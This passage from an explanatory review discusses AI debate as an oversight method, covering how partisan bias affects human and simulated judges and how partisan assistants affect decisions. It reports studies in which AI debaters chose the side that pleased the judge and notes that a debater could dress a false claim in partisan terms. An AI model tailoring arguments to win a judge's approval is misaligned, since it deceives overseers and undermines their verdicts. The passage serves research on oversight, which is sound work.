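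Earlier experiments give reason to expect that debate will have trouble with identity-laden claims, the critical case, but won't fail completely. Deans-Browne and his colleagues found that people with extreme beliefs rated a bad argument for their own side above a good argument against it, while people who leaned only slightly rated the good argument higher. If debate judges do the same, a debate about an identity-laden claim would mostly determine the verdicts of people near the middle.

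Stolp and colleagues' left-pleasing and right-pleasing facts would suit a test of whether debate reduces partisan bias. Researchers could have two AI systems debate each statement in front of judges from both sides, while a second group of judges sees a consultancy. If debate reduces the bias, the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome truths should be smaller after a debate than after a consultancy. A general rise in accuracy would not be enough to show this. Some of the remaining gap could come from prior beliefs rather than wishes, but an organisation that needs correct verdicts would want to know its size either way.

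### Partisan assistants and tailored arguments

In *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making but Reduces Trust*, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied AI assistants rather than debaters. They had 2,500 people evaluate information with the help of versions of GPT-4o that had different political leanings. Participants performed better, showed less bias and engaged more with the task when their assistant was partisan than when it was neutral. The gains in performance and bias were larger when participants encountered opposing views. Yet participants underrated the partisan assistants and overrated the neutral ones.

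This fits with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that an AI system becomes less persuasive when people think it favours the other party. Trusting an adviser less can improve people's judgement if it makes them check what they are told. When Lai and colleagues gave people two assistants, with leanings on either side of their own views, the gap between the assistants' actual and perceived usefulness disappeared. This arrangement resembles a debate, but the assistants were helping with a task and did not have to defend assigned answers.

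According to Carro and colleagues, Shi and colleagues (2024) had AI systems with different personas debate controversial issues to try to reduce readers' confirmation bias. The debates changed readers' beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, although they somewhat protected people with a strong tendency toward bias.

Judges' biases can also influence what the AI systems say. In earlier work on subjective questions, Carro's team let AI debaters choose a side after learning about the judge. The debaters tended to choose the side that suited the judge over the one they had favoured before. Assigning the sides, as both main experiments did, prevents this, but a debater can still adapt its arguments to what it knows about the judge, for instance by presenting a false claim in terms the judge's party likes.

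Rahman and colleagues tested such tailoring only on AI judges, each given the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of a real participant. These simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew their profiles and 77.3% when the debaters did not, so tailoring did not appear to reduce their accuracy. But both sides could tailor their arguments, which may have cancelled any advantage.

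The simulated judges are also a poor guide to how people would react. After a debate, they agreed with the verdicts of the people they imitated on about 66% of claims, compared with about 61% expected for two unrelated judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time. Adding the personal details did not improve the match, since AI judges without them agreed with the human judges slightly more often (68%).
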